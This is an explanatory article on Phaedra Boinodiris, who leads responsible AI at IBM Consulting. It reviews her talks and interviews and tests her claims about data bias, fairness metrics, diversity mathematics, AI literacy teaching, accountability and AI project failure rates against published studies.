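# Phaedra Boinodiris's talks, podcasts and interviews on responsible AI

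## Who is Phaedra Boinodiris, and where has she spoken about AI?

Phaedra Boinodiris is a technologist in North Carolina who leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting. Responsible AI means building and using artificial intelligence so that it is fair, explainable, robust, private and accountable. "Explainable" means that people can learn why an AI system produced an output that affects them, such as a decision on their loan. IBM also calls this work trustworthy AI, and her job titles have included both names. She speaks about it to executives, public officials and schoolchildren, and consistently argues that AI needs people from well outside computer science.

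### From video games to AI ethics

Her career began in video games. She co-founded WomenGamers.com, a website for women who play games, and used it to launch a scholarship for women studying game design. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school, describes it as the first such scholarship in the United States, but most later biographies call it "one of the first".

Boinodiris joined IBM as its first global lead for serious games, which are video games with a purpose other than entertainment. In *Building Trustworthy AI* (2022), an episode of Smart Talks with IBM, she told the psychologist Laurie Santos that the idea was to solve complex problems by putting real data and processes into sophisticated games. She also wrote a book on the subject, *Serious Games for Business*. According to an older biography from the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina,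 she had five patents and helped start IBM's first programme for schools.

Boinodiris said her interest in AI ethics came from reading the news. Santos suggested that it had grown out of games, but she didn't quite agree. In games, she was interested in what a non-player character (one that software controls) could do, and how AI could make a game more fun. Later, she grew frustrated at news reports of people using AI with bad intent, and as she studied the field, she concluded that organisations with the best of intentions could also cause harm by accident. She has told much the same story ever since, with increasing emphasis on the well-meaning organisations.

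### The practice, the book and the council

Accounts differ on whether Boinodiris founded or co-founded the IBM practice. eSpeakers' *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a listing for event organisers, says she founded it in 2019. KMWorld's *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a speaker page for a series of knowledge management conferences, says she co-founded it and gives no year. Her own account is closer to KMWorld's: in Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Trustworthy AI and Ethics with IBM Consulting's Phaedra Boinodiris* (2024), an episode of the podcast AI Interrogator, she said that she "worked with leadership at IBM" to establish a set of services for clients. "Co-founded" is the safer word, and the 2019 date rests on the eSpeakers listing.

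She also represents the consulting business on IBM's AI ethics board and runs an internal centre of excellence. Any IBM employee can join the centre to work on responsible AI projects and share what they learn.

Biographies also differ on the credit for her best-known book, *AI for the Rest of Us*. IBM's current biography, *Phaedra Boinodiris*, lists her as the author, while another IBM biography correctly lists her as "co-author". She wrote the book with Beth Rudden, and in an article of the same title looking back on it after two years, the two refer to the time "when we released" it. Several of the biographies that organisers give to audiences leave Rudden out. The book was on sale by April 2024, since the AI Interrogator host mentioned it when introducing Boinodiris that month.

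Two of her honours are easy to misdate. Many of her biographies list a United Nations award for women in science and technology and a place among the "Top 100 Women in the Games Industry" in one sentence that begins "In 2019", but the Kenan Institute dates the games honour to 2007. IBM's biography calls her "2030 Responsible AI Leader of the Year", a title she received for 2024 from an organisation named AI 2030.

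Outside IBM, she co-founded the Future World Alliance, a non-profit that develops teaching on AI ethics for schools. In April 2024 she was working on a doctorate in AI and ethics, at University College Dublin according to several biographies. The newest biographies no longer mention the doctorate.

Her one government appointment is to North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which Governor Josh Stein created by executive order on 2 September 2025. The council advises the governor and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training (Office of the Governor of North Carolina, 2025). The same order set up an AI oversight team in every state agency and a public training programme on AI literacy and fraud. The N.C. Department of Information Technology (2025) lists her as a member alongside legislators, state officials and people from industry, including the chief technology officer of the software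 company SAS. The council has since produced a statewide AI roadmap, which the department presents in *AI Leadership Council*. The roadmap makes recommendations on policy, governance, ethics and literacy, but how much of it is her work is not public.

### Where she has spoken

Most of what anyone can check about her views is in four interviews whose full text is public. In the June 2022 episode of Smart Talks, she talked mainly about AI that predicts or decides. One example was a client that wanted a model to infer its employees' skills, including what kind of communicators they were.

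By the time Boinodiris appeared on AI Interrogator in April 2024, she had widened her subject to include generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. She used image generators as her examples, partly because anyone can try one and see how the training data affects the result.

In December 2024, IBM published a written question-and-answer piece, Boinodiris (2024), in *AI ethics and governance in 2025*. She named literacy, by which she meant the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI, as the most important ethical issue for the coming year, with accountability a close second.

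The longest of the three podcasts is Pondering AI's *AI Literacy for All with Phaedra Boinodiris* (2025), which runs 43 minutes. Near the end, she discussed agentic AI, which takes a series of actions on a person's behalf with little human involvement at each step. She explained that such an agent may take another model's output as its input, which leaves fewer chances for a human to catch a mistake.

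Her other appearances are harder to document. KMWorld lists her at six of its conferences from 2018 to 2026, but without session titles. It shows her current biography even on pages for past years, so the 2018 page mentions her 2025 appointment and doesn't establish what she talked about in 2018, which may not have been AI ethics. *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a speaker page on the event site of the Spanish state-owned defence engineering company Isdefe, links her to a 2025 conference on responsible AI in Jaén, also without a session title. Boinodiris herself is the source for two more appearances, a talk to Girl Scouts at Duke University and a presentation to what she called "the European trilateral commission". She presumably meant the European group of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for politicians, executives and academics.

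| Date | Appearance | Host and format | Audience | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022, 2025, 2026 | KMWorld conferences | Conference listings, no session titles | Knowledge-management professionals | No |
| 28 June 2022 | Smart Talks with IBM | Laurie Santos; podcast, 28 minutes | Business and general listeners | Yes |
| Spring 2023 | Summit at Duke University | Joint talk with a friend from Microsoft | Girl Scouts; 400 troops, by her count | No |
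| 8 April 2024 | AI Interrogator | Kate Bevan, Infosys Knowledge Institute; podcast | Business and technology listeners | Yes |
| Late 2024 | "European trilateral commission" | Presentation | Presumably the forum's members | No |
| 6 December 2024 | Interview on AI ethics in 2025 | IBM; written questions and answers | Readers of IBM's website | Yes |
| 2 April 2025 | Pondering AI | Kimberly Nevala of SAS; podcast, 43 minutes | General and business listeners | Yes |
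| 2025 | Responsible AI conference, Jaén | Isdefe event site; speaker listing | Conference delegates | No |

The Duke session looks least like the others. She told Bevan that she and her friend asked the girls for examples of AI that had delighted them and of AI whose output they thought unfair, and that their answers led into a conversation about training data. She says she works mainly with middle and high school pupils and uses games to introduce the subject, which connects this work to the first half of her career.

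Several more appearances have no firm date:

- The Innovation Show, a podcast whose host met her while presenting the technology stage at the Fifteen Seconds Festival in Graz, Austria. She presumably spoke there too.
- Public Sector Network's *Welcome from the Chair*, a session on AI governance for people who work in government.
- A talent event of the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, the charitable arm of the American business lobby. Its speaker page has her biography and no talk title.
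- A recording at UNC Kenan-Flagler, from a women's workshop for MBA candidates.
- A guest spot on the internet radio network VoiceAmerica. VoiceAmerica's *Phaedra Boinodiris* lists her earlier publications but not *AI for the Rest of Us*, so it probably predates the book.

### Who hosts the interviews, and who pays

None of the four interviews with a public text comes from an independent news organisation. Smart Talks is the clearest case, because Pushkin Industries and iHeartMedia produce it with IBM, and its presenter, the writer Malcolm Gladwell, ends by telling listeners that it is "a paid advertisement from IBM". Santos, a Yale professor with her own Pushkin podcast, asked some good questions. But she also asked what the process would look like for a business that wanted IBM's help with trustworthy AI, which invited Boinodiris to describe the product. Boinodiris answered by describing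 the workshops that IBM runs for clients' leaders.

IBM's written interview is even closer to company publishing. It lists Boinodiris herself as the author, and links to IBM's AI governance software and consulting services appear below her answers.

The other two hosts work for different technology companies. Kate Bevan, who hosts AI Interrogator, has over 20 years of experience in journalism and broadcasting. She is a senior editor at Infosys, which owns the institute behind the show and sells consulting and IT services, as IBM Consulting does. Kimberly Nevala is a strategic advisor at SAS, which sells analytics and AI software. According to her show's notes, guests' opinions are not those of SAS. Neither company has an obvious reason to promote IBM, though both have a reason to want business listeners to take AI governance seriously.

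The questioning was friendly throughout. Bevan asked whether anyone was succeeding in holding AI to account, and cited the backlash after a Google model generated an image of a black pope. Boinodiris called it an interesting example and moved on to a question she likes to ask organisations, about who in the company is accountable, and Bevan did not press her. Nevala raised the objection that companies will only be as accountable as they have to be, but immediately added that she disagreed with it. None of the three interviewers asked where a statistic came from. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what Boinodiris thinks and how she puts it, but weak evidence that the facts she cites are right.

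There may be press interviews that question her more critically. The Kenan Institute describes her as a contributor to articles in *Forbes* and *Fast Company* and to NPR, the American public radio network, but gives no titles or dates. The technology news site VentureBeat has published a piece she wrote herself as a guest author.

### The talks on offer through speakers' bureaus

Event organisers can also hire her through speakers' bureaus. Leading Authorities' *Phaedra Boinodiris* lists guideline fees of $10,000 to $20,000 for a talk in the eastern United States, $35,000 to $55,000 in Europe, and $75,000 or more in Asia.

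Her main talk, "AI for the Rest of Us", shares its title with the book. She illustrates it with comics she draws by hand and includes stories of AI at work in industry and government. eSpeakers offers it as a keynote of 30 to 60 minutes for all employees, whatever their skills or background. Its advertised message is that the world needs "a billion more humans literate in AI systems" and that the listener should be one of them. The blurb differs slightly between bureaus and may have changed over time. A-Speakers' *Phaedra Boinodiris* lists AI ethics as the topic, while Leading Authorities lists ethics and governance and adds examples from generative AI.

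A second talk, "How to seed Responsible AI Ambassadors in an Organization", is for people who would set up a centre of excellence like IBM's. The aim is to develop ambassadors across the business whom colleagues can go to with a problem, more than to build a team of experts.

"What Archaeology can teach us about Responsible AI" is the oddest of her talks and probably the most original. It starts at Knossos, the Minoans' Bronze Age palace on Crete. What people know of the past comes from written or spoken words and from whatever happened to survive, and observers' biases shape what later generations take as fact. Boinodiris applies the same caution to the data used in AI, and asks organisations to track where their data came from and what has happened to it since. The talk best suits data scientists and their managers, though it requires no technical background. The London Speaker Bureau lists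 it as a joint talk with Beth Rudden. Leading Authorities lists Boinodiris alone, but its description still includes the phrase "as they explain", apparently left over from the joint version.

The London bureau offers a talk for schools on how play, technology, social projects and entrepreneurship can engage pupils and help teachers. Judging by its description, the talk is meant more for the adults who run schools than for the children. The same listing includes an introductory lecture on blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and its uses for the United Nations' development goals.

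Speaker bureaus' descriptions of her are advertising, and one conflicts with what she teaches. A-Speakers promises that she will help organisations build "bias-free AI", but in the Smart Talks interview she said that "all data is biased" and that the danger lies in building systems without recognising it.

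## Why does she say AI cannot be left to engineers?

Boinodiris starts with the data that models are built from. On Pondering AI, she said that choosing it takes "well over 70%" of the effort of developing a model, though most people picture computer scientists coding alone in a room. Her favourite definition of data is "an artifact of the human experience", since people produce it or build the machines that do. People are biased, so their data is too, and a model built from it mirrors those biases.

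The definition may have come from her co-author, Beth Rudden. A text on the site gotcha!, which also profiles Boinodiris, praises a colleague named Beth for seeing data as "artifacts of human behavior".

Boinodiris argues that the hard part of building a model is answering questions about the data. Does it represent all the kinds of people the model will affect? Did they consent to its collection? Would an expert in the field choose it for this problem? She also asks whether AI suits the task at all and whether it gives its users more power. Programming courses don't prepare people to answer these questions, so she wants philosophers, linguists, lawyers, psychologists and anthropologists on the team, along with people who know the field in question. She calls AI a "sociotechnical" problem, one that depends on people and institutions as well as technology, so a tool alone cannot solve it.

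In an article for IBM, Boinodiris says the forms companies use to ask model owners about risks don't work on their own, because many owners can't see how a model could be unfair if it collects no personally identifiable information. (Such a model can still be unfair if, for example, it uses postcodes, which often correlate with race.) She would rather have people with very different lives discuss disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. She complains that many technologists know nothing about it because their teachers told them to skip the humanities.

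### The 70% and the 188 biases

Both numbers she uses in this argument are weak. She gives no source for the 70%, either on the podcast or in the IBM article. It resembles an old rule of thumb among data scientists that preparing data takes most of a project. But preparing data includes cleaning, labelling and merging files, which is largely technical work. Even a correct figure therefore wouldn't show that 70% of the job is social. The figure also doesn't fit a company that buys a ready-made chatbot and chooses none of its training data.

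Boinodiris gives the second number differently in different interviews. She told the Infosys Knowledge Institute in 2024 that people have "over 188 biases and counting", and a year later she said "over 180". The figure probably comes from a popular chart of cognitive biases. The GitHub user jm3 shares a version with "180+" entries, *Cognitive Bias Codex*, and credits the categories to Buster Benson. The World Economic Forum (2021) published the chart with a count of 188, but mistakenly called them all "confirmation biases", which are only one kind. Before Boinodiris's interviews, SiliconANGLE (2019) had already credited IBM's research with finding over 180 human biases that can get into AI models. IBM also uses the figure on an undated page, without explaining who identified the biases.

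A cognitive bias is a habit of thought, such as judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. A dataset can be biased even if nobody reasoned badly. For example, if a hospital builds a model from its own patients' records and few of those patients are poor, the model may work badly for poor people. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) lists eight sources of bias in AI, and developers' cognitive bias is only one of them. Boinodiris could drop the number, since her argument depends only on the premise that data reflects the people and institutions behind it.

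### Explaining a prediction to a passenger on the Titanic

Her best example of what non-engineers contribute comes from the Smart Talks with IBM interview. IBM's Academy of Technology, an internal programme for new ideas, ran a project on what the Titanic could teach about explainable AI. The participants imagined a model that predicted a passenger's chance of getting a place in a life raft, and split into two groups. The data scientists ran "explainers", tools that estimate which facts about a passenger influenced the prediction. The social scientists and designers worked on how to present the prediction and its accuracy so that the passenger could act on it. A passenger might refuse to board, ask for a second opinion, or contest the output by saying "I upgraded to first class just yesterday".

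The upgrade is the most telling of the three. An explainer can show that a third-class ticket lowered the passenger's chances, but not that the ticket is out of date. The passenger knows it is, so someone has to design a way for her to object.

Boinodiris doesn't mention that explanations can backfire. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations made people trust an AI system's suggestions more, whether or not they were right. Showing people sources worked better because it made them more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This gives some support for having every user ask "Where did this output come from?", as she wants, though showing a source for an answer is much easier than tracing the training data behind it.

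### What the image generators drew

Two of her other stories come from Girl Scouts she met at Duke University in spring 2023. One girl had used an image generator that redraws people from their photos. It turned her father and brothers into cowboys, presidents and astronauts, but it showed her, her sisters and her mother "in various states of undress". Another girl, from Nepal, had asked for a painting of two children in her mountain village. The mountains came out beautifully, but the children had blond hair and blue eyes, and the girl said, "This doesn't look like my people."

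Boinodiris blames the training data, but she acknowledges that a single picture proves little, because the same prompt entered a thousand times can produce a thousand different images. Someone has to count many images to show a pattern, so she likes a video from the London Interdisciplinary School. By her account, statisticians asked an image generator for a typical doctor, chief executive, prisoner, caregiver or terrorist, and measured which genders, ethnicities and skin colours appeared. They then asked for a Barbie doll from each country. The South American dolls had fair skin and blonde hair, the German one wore something like an SS uniform, and several of the African ones held machine guns.

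Others deserve some of the credit. According to the London Interdisciplinary School's *How AI Image Generators Make Bias Worse*, the Barbies came from a since-deleted BuzzFeed article, and an undergraduate's end-of-year project inspired the video. The school's references include a Bloomberg investigation of bias in image generators, which is probably the source of the counting. Business Insider reported that BuzzFeed had made the dolls with one generator, Midjourney, and warned readers that the pictures revealed biases in AI models. Critics on Twitter pointed to the German doll's uniform and the gun in the South Sudanese doll's hands.

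The choice of Midjourney matters because image generators differ. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* notes that studies usually look only at Midjourney, while the makers of other tools have tried seriously to diversify their output but have so far found no effective remedy. Video generators have the problem too. GirlTalkHQ's *AI-Generated Videos About “Leadership” Show Women And People Of Color* quotes a Wired study of an earlier version of Sora, which found that the pilots, chief executives and college professors in its videos were men.

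More varied training data wouldn't settle what a good picture is. When Kate Bevan raised Google's AI-generated image of a black pope, she said that some people might see progress in it while others thought it terrible. Somebody has to choose whether a generator should represent the popes of history or the Catholics of today.

### Rival meanings of fairness

The word "fair" raises the same difficulty. Everyone expects AI to be fair, Boinodiris told Bevan, but "what I think is fair might not be what you think is fair". She named equality, equity and meritocracy as rival views of fairness, and asked how a team would measure its chosen view in a model.

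An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A college has 60 places, and two groups of 100 people apply. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30. Under a standard called statistical parity, the college admits the same share of each group, so each gets 30 places. Every qualified applicant from B then gets in, but only half of those from A do. Under another standard, called equal opportunity, every qualified applicant has the same chance. Two-thirds of the 90 qualified applicants get in, 40 from A and 20 from B, so group A gets twice as many places as group B even though the same number of people applied from each.

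| Standard | Places for A | Places for B | Share of A's qualified applicants admitted | Share of B's qualified applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 30 | 30 | 50% | 100% |
| Equal chances for the qualified | 40 | 20 | 67% | 67% |

To meet both standards and still fill its places, the college would have to admit at least 15 unqualified people from B while turning away 45 qualified applicants. More generally, de Souza Santos and colleagues explain that achieving fairness under one definition may reduce it under another. IBM's open-source toolkit, AI Fairness 360, offers more than 70 fairness metrics.

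An engineer can calculate all of them, but choosing between them depends on what the college is for and why fewer people in group B are qualified. If B's schools are worse, the 40–20 split may perpetuate an earlier injustice. Boinodiris is most convincing here, because knowing how to program gives nobody special authority over that choice. A degree in anthropology doesn't either, which is a reason to ask the applicants as well.

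### "It's about math"

Boinodiris goes further, claiming that mixed teams build more accurate models. "It's not about morality; it's about math," she said in IBM's December 2024 interview. She sets out the maths in her IBM article. GovTech's *The Importance of Diversity in AI Isn’t Opinion, it’s Math* is a shorter, sponsored version of that article.

The article relies on the diversity prediction theorem. Several people each guess a number, and the crowd's guess is the average. Then:

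crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

"Diversity" is the average squared distance between each person's guess and the crowd's. The equation is always true, but Boinodiris takes it to mean that the crowd's error is small when diversity is large. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this doesn't follow, because changing the guesses can change both diversity and the average individual error.

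Suppose the true answer is 100. Guesses of 90 and 110 average 100, so the crowd is exactly right. Guesses of 90 and 150 are more diverse, but they average 120. Diversity rises from 100 to 900, but the average individual squared error rises from 100 to 1,300, so the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 400. Extra diversity helps only when it exceeds the extra individual error.

She also cites a 2004 mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of weaker problem solvers can beat a group of the strongest. Hong and Page assume that no member ever makes a solution worse, and that whenever a solution falls short of the best one, someone in the pool can improve it. Romaniega argues that these assumptions nearly guarantee the result, and proves that the more able group does better under different assumptions. Romaniega is criticising the maths, and still counts diversity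 as one important factor in good decisions.

In both results, "diversity" means different guesses or different ways of attacking a problem, not differences in gender, ethnicity or profession. People from different backgrounds may or may not differ in these ways. Boinodiris's article also says that members of a wise crowd don't know each other's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with her wish to get everyone around one table.

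Experiments are better evidence, and they support her in part. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information in a job application. They randomly gave some engineers training data that covered a skewed sample of people, and gave the others data without that flaw. Some of those with the skewed data also got a reminder about bias, either alone or with a jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

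The skewed data was the main cause of biased predictions, as Boinodiris would expect. But Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code. They did find that two men's errors tended to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. This benefit of diversity comes from combining two separately built models, so a mixed team that builds one model together may not get it. The reminder improved accuracy but did little about bias. The guide reduced bias for those who understood it, but most of the engineers didn't follow its advice.

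The experiment doesn't test her main proposal. All the participants were engineers, and only about 5% were Black or Latino. The researchers also supplied the data, whereas Boinodiris expects a mixed team to help by choosing better data. The 2026 study by de Souza Santos and colleagues looked at real teams, using 25 interviews about four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. Staff said diversity helped them to spot bias and empathise with users, but the researchers didn't measure whether the resulting models were fairer or more accurate.

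So her slogan emphasises the weaker argument. The people a model affects should have a say in what counts as fair, and that argument doesn't depend on a theorem. The claim about accuracy may well be true of some teams, but the maths she cites doesn't prove it.

### What she asks of schools

Boinodiris objects that universities tend to teach AI in the engineering school, which attracts students who already think of themselves as future coders or data scientists and leads everyone else to think AI isn't for them and stay away. "It really bugs me," she told Laurie Santos in 2022. She wants schools to teach AI in civics classes as well as in computer science, and engineering schools to work with schools of government and philosophy. She thinks educators have to "unlearn" their assumptions about who belongs in the conversation.

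Boinodiris now puts AI literacy first in her message. She wants people to be able to question a model's data and ask who is accountable for it, rather than take more coding lessons. When Kimberly Nevala asked whether to teach people how AI works or how to work with it, Boinodiris answered "yes and yes", but added that people must understand a model's limitations before they can be "critical consumers" of it.

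Boinodiris isn't alone in using games with teenagers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions them as a way to reach younger users, as part of a wider case for literacy teaching as a remedy for over-reliance. For everyone else, she sees a role for libraries and museums, because people already trust them and go to them to learn. She wants the habit of asking questions like these to become "muscle memory":

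- Who is accountable for this model?
- What training data lies behind this output?
- How much better does the model perform than a human being?
- When did someone last audit it, how often does that happen, and what do the auditors look for?

Unlike a hospital buying a system, a teenager using a free chatbot mostly can't insist on answers. The most practical question for her is whether the output is right, a simpler question that Boinodiris also recommends.

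### Does AI literacy teaching change how people use AI?

Recent evidence suggests that it can, at least for a few days. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, why they make mistakes and how to judge their answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

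Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their final answers were only slightly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test.

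Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru whose title reports that a brief AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The two results are compatible, since a pupil can learn to repair a poor prompt and still believe a confident wrong answer. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that students with higher AI literacy use AI no less but check it more. It bases this argument on earlier literature and did not test whether teaching has this effect.

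The French workshop covered only part of what Boinodiris means by literacy. It focused on prompts and answers and left out consent, accountability, checking facts against outside sources, and deciding when not to use AI at all. A civics class like the one she proposes would need its own trial, and a questionnaire wouldn't be enough to judge it, because the French pupils' reported attitudes to AI did not predict how they used it.

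## What does she tell executives to do?

Boinodiris asks executives who is accountable for an AI model, a question she also wants teenagers to ask. She told the Infosys Knowledge Institute in 2024 that she regularly asks organisations who among them is accountable for equitable outcomes from AI. She usually gets one of three answers, all of which worry her: "we don't use AI", "no one" and "everyone".

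She called the first answer "baloney", because somebody in the organisation will be using AI, and the software it licenses probably includes some. "No one" is worrying for obvious reasons, and in her IBM article *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* she writes that it is the most common of the three. She gives no counts, so this is her impression of her audiences. She calls "everyone" "at least a noble answer", but asks whether anyone is accountable if everyone is.

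Some experts would defend "everyone". In IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI ethics in action*, Rob Reich of Stanford University says that companies can't just appoint a chief ethics officer and carry on as usual, because ethics "has to be everyone's responsibility". Guy Pearce agrees with Boinodiris, and warns in IBM's *AI decision-making* that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The two views are compatible. For example, a hospital expects every nurse to wash their hands and also puts someone in charge of infection control.

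### Who should be in charge?

Boinodiris wants named people to do the job, with a "funded mandate" and enough power to audit a model or shut down a project. "It can't just be a side gig," she writes. She is wary of giving the job to the chief technology officer because someone whose role is to launch AI has little incentive to stop it, and she repeats the common comparison to a fox watching the henhouse.

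She is more hopeful about chief information security officers, who she said were increasingly getting the job. They already handle privacy law and cybersecurity, so they may have the right mindset. Checking models for discrimination is new to them, though, and on that she said "we'll see". In an interview for Techstrong AI's *AI leadership insights navigating AI governance challenges*, she complained that many companies leave their security leaders out of discussions about AI. That looks unwise, since 41% of organisations surveyed by Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, had already had an AI privacy breach or security incident.

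In 2022 she told Smart Talks with IBM that technical leaders used to run responsible AI, but that within three years 80% of those in charge were "non technical business leaders", such as compliance, diversity or legal chiefs. The figure almost certainly comes from *AI ethics in action*. For that report, the IBM Institute for Business Value asked 1,200 executives in 22 countries in mid-2021 which function was primarily accountable for AI ethics. Eighty per cent named a non-technical one, up from 15% in a 2018 survey.

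So the 80% is a share of executives' answers, not of the people doing the job. The chief executive was the most common answer, named by 28%, while 10% named the general counsel and only 6% named risk and compliance officers. A chief executive is accountable for everything a company does, so some of these answers may mean that nobody in particular is responsible for AI ethics. That would fit what Boinodiris hears from her audiences. The share naming security chiefs fell by 11 percentage points between the two surveys, so if companies have since turned to them, as she says, the trend has reversed.

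A newer survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, *The AI ethics trust engine* (October 2025), suggests that companies still haven't settled on who should be accountable for AI ethics. The study, conducted with the University of Notre Dame and with contributions from Boinodiris, covered 915 executives. AI ethics boards were primarily accountable in 19% of organisations, boards of directors in 16%, and risk and compliance departments in 13%. More than half of the executives (53%) said their governing bodies for AI ethics were not effective. The study suggests that companies fail when they leave the whole job to one department, so appointing someone is only a start. Boinodiris likewise wants lawyers, communications staff and people who understand models to share the work.

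### What the job involves

On Pondering AI and in her IBM article, Boinodiris gives the person in charge a long list of duties:

- **Agree values.** Persuade colleagues that the organisation's models should reflect its values, which usually takes steady support from the chief executive or the board.
- **Keep an inventory.** Record every model the organisation has bought or built. Each gets a factsheet with its purpose, the person accountable for it, where its data came from, and the results of its audits.
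- **Track regulation.** Follow existing laws and those on the way.
- **Go beyond the law.** A model can be "lawful but awful", so the organisation needs ethical standards of its own.
- **Train people.** Teach auditors how to check that a model behaves as intended, and buyers how to choose models that meet the organisation's standards.
- **Protect people who object.** Collect complaints from users, and make sure employees can raise concerns without fear for their jobs.

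The inventory is the most concrete of these duties and may be the most laborious. Gartner found that 40% of organisations had thousands of AI models in use. In the 2025 IBM survey, only 37% had even partly adopted an inventory of their AI projects. Buyers may also struggle to fill in the factsheets. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's accountable when AI fails* cites an analysis that found model cards, the usual document for such facts, in fewer than half of nearly 75,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

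Boinodiris knows that employees may treat the inventory as a chore. She writes that many have no incentive to fill in the forms thoughtfully, so companies should measure and reward the behaviour they want. She also offers impatient colleagues a benefit, since developers can launch sooner if they use datasets and methods that the governance team has approved in advance.

### The workshop, step by step

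To teach all this, Boinodiris runs workshops in which people from different departments work through a use of AI they care about. They use design thinking, a group method that starts from the experience of the people a product will affect. In IBM's version, a group might begin by mapping what a user thinks, sees, hears and feels.

Her best example is a Californian company that wanted to use AI to make school assessments fairer. Standard tests put some pupils at a disadvantage, including those who are neurodivergent or whose first language isn't English. When the group listed the values the tool should reflect, they included kindness. Boinodiris said you can't just tell a software architect to "go make this model be kind". So the organisers asked neurodivergent people and non-native English speakers what they would want from such a tool.

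She doesn't say what they decided, so the last column below is an invented example of how her five steps could turn kindness into something a developer can build.

| Step | Question for the group | Possible answer for the school tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case and strategy | Does this use of AI serve our mission? | Yes, if it shows what pupils know when a standard test misses it |
| 2. Effects | What is the main aim, what other good could it do, and what harm could it do by accident? | Fairer marks and less anxiety, but the tool might mistake a slow reader for a weak pupil |
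| 3. Principles | Given the possible harm, which values must the tool reflect? | Kindness, fairness and privacy |
| 4. Requirements for the model | What must the developers build into it? | It ignores response time, and explains mistakes without ridicule |
| 5. Requirements for the systems around it | What else has to be in place? | A teacher reviews every low mark, and pupils can ask for another kind of assessment |

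The fourth and fifth steps are the most useful, because a buyer can put "a teacher reviews every low mark" in a contract and later check whether it happens, which isn't possible with "kindness". But the method doesn't settle disagreements about what the value means. One parent may think it kind to soften bad news about a child's reading, while another wants to hear it plainly and early enough to get help.

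In the other case, Boinodiris worked with a "very large police department". Its experts in policing and social work hadn't realised how much their knowledge mattered to AI models in their field. During these exercises, she says, such people start to think "oh crap, I really belong here". A social worker may well foresee harms that a programmer would miss. But she doesn't mention any residents taking part, though they have the most to lose from a bad police model. The school project is better in this respect because it consulted people like those the tool would assess.

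Kimberly Nevala asked for a striking case in which this kind of work changed a product or led a company to drop one. Boinodiris said this happened "all the time" and told the kindness story. In it, a group thinks harder about a product, but she didn't say whether the company built the tool or how pupils fared with it.

### Centres of excellence

To spread the habit beyond the people who attend a workshop, Boinodiris recommends a centre of excellence like IBM's, whose members act as ambassadors across the business. She told Laurie Santos that a company gets the right culture when these members constantly share what they learn.

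The financial company Fidelity Investments has a centre with a more formal role, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value. It is part of the data department, includes people from every business unit, and takes part in each step from choosing a supplier to evaluating a model. Boinodiris's ambassadors are closer to volunteers. They can warn a colleague about a bad project but can't stop it, so a company that sets up a centre still needs someone who can. Only 26% of organisations in the 2025 survey had ambassadors.

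### Do 85% of AI projects fail?

Boinodiris argues that doing all this costs less than neglecting it. On Pondering AI, she cited a statistic that 85% of AI projects fail. She gave three reasons: companies don't tie the investment to their strategy, they lack skills, and people don't trust the models. She argued that trust requires accountability, so good governance is in a company's own interest.

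The 85% figure is probably a misreported forecast. Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that people misread this as a failure rate and repeated it. The original wording fits Boinodiris's argument about bias, but it was only a prediction, and the period it covered ended more than two years before she spoke. In a separate survey, Gartner (2018) found that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations considered their AI projects very or extremely successful.

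In 2022 she had given Santos a different figure, saying that "about eighty percent" of AI investments get stuck at the trial stage, more often than not because people don't trust the results. She credited IBM's research but named no study, and the source remains unclear. An IBM paper, *Scaling AI Not Risks*, makes a similar argument about models stuck in "proof of concept purgatory". But another IBM report puts the failure rate for AI projects at about half, and Gartner's survey of 699 people in late 2021 found that 54% of projects got from pilot to production.

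Newer studies are also discouraging, though they measure different things. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* and FastForward's *Enterprises continue to struggle to find AI success* each report a result from IBM's 2025 study of chief executives. Çelebi (2026) reports an S&P Global survey of over 1,000 companies in North America and Europe. The most discouraging figure comes from researchers at MIT's NANDA initiative.

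| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, late 2021 | Projects that went from pilot to production | 54% |
| IBM, 2025 | Projects that delivered the expected return | 25% |
| IBM, 2025 | Projects that reached the whole company | 16% |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Trial projects that companies dropped before production | 46% |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Companies that abandoned most of their AI projects | 42%, up from 17% a year earlier |
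| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Generative AI pilots that failed | 95% |

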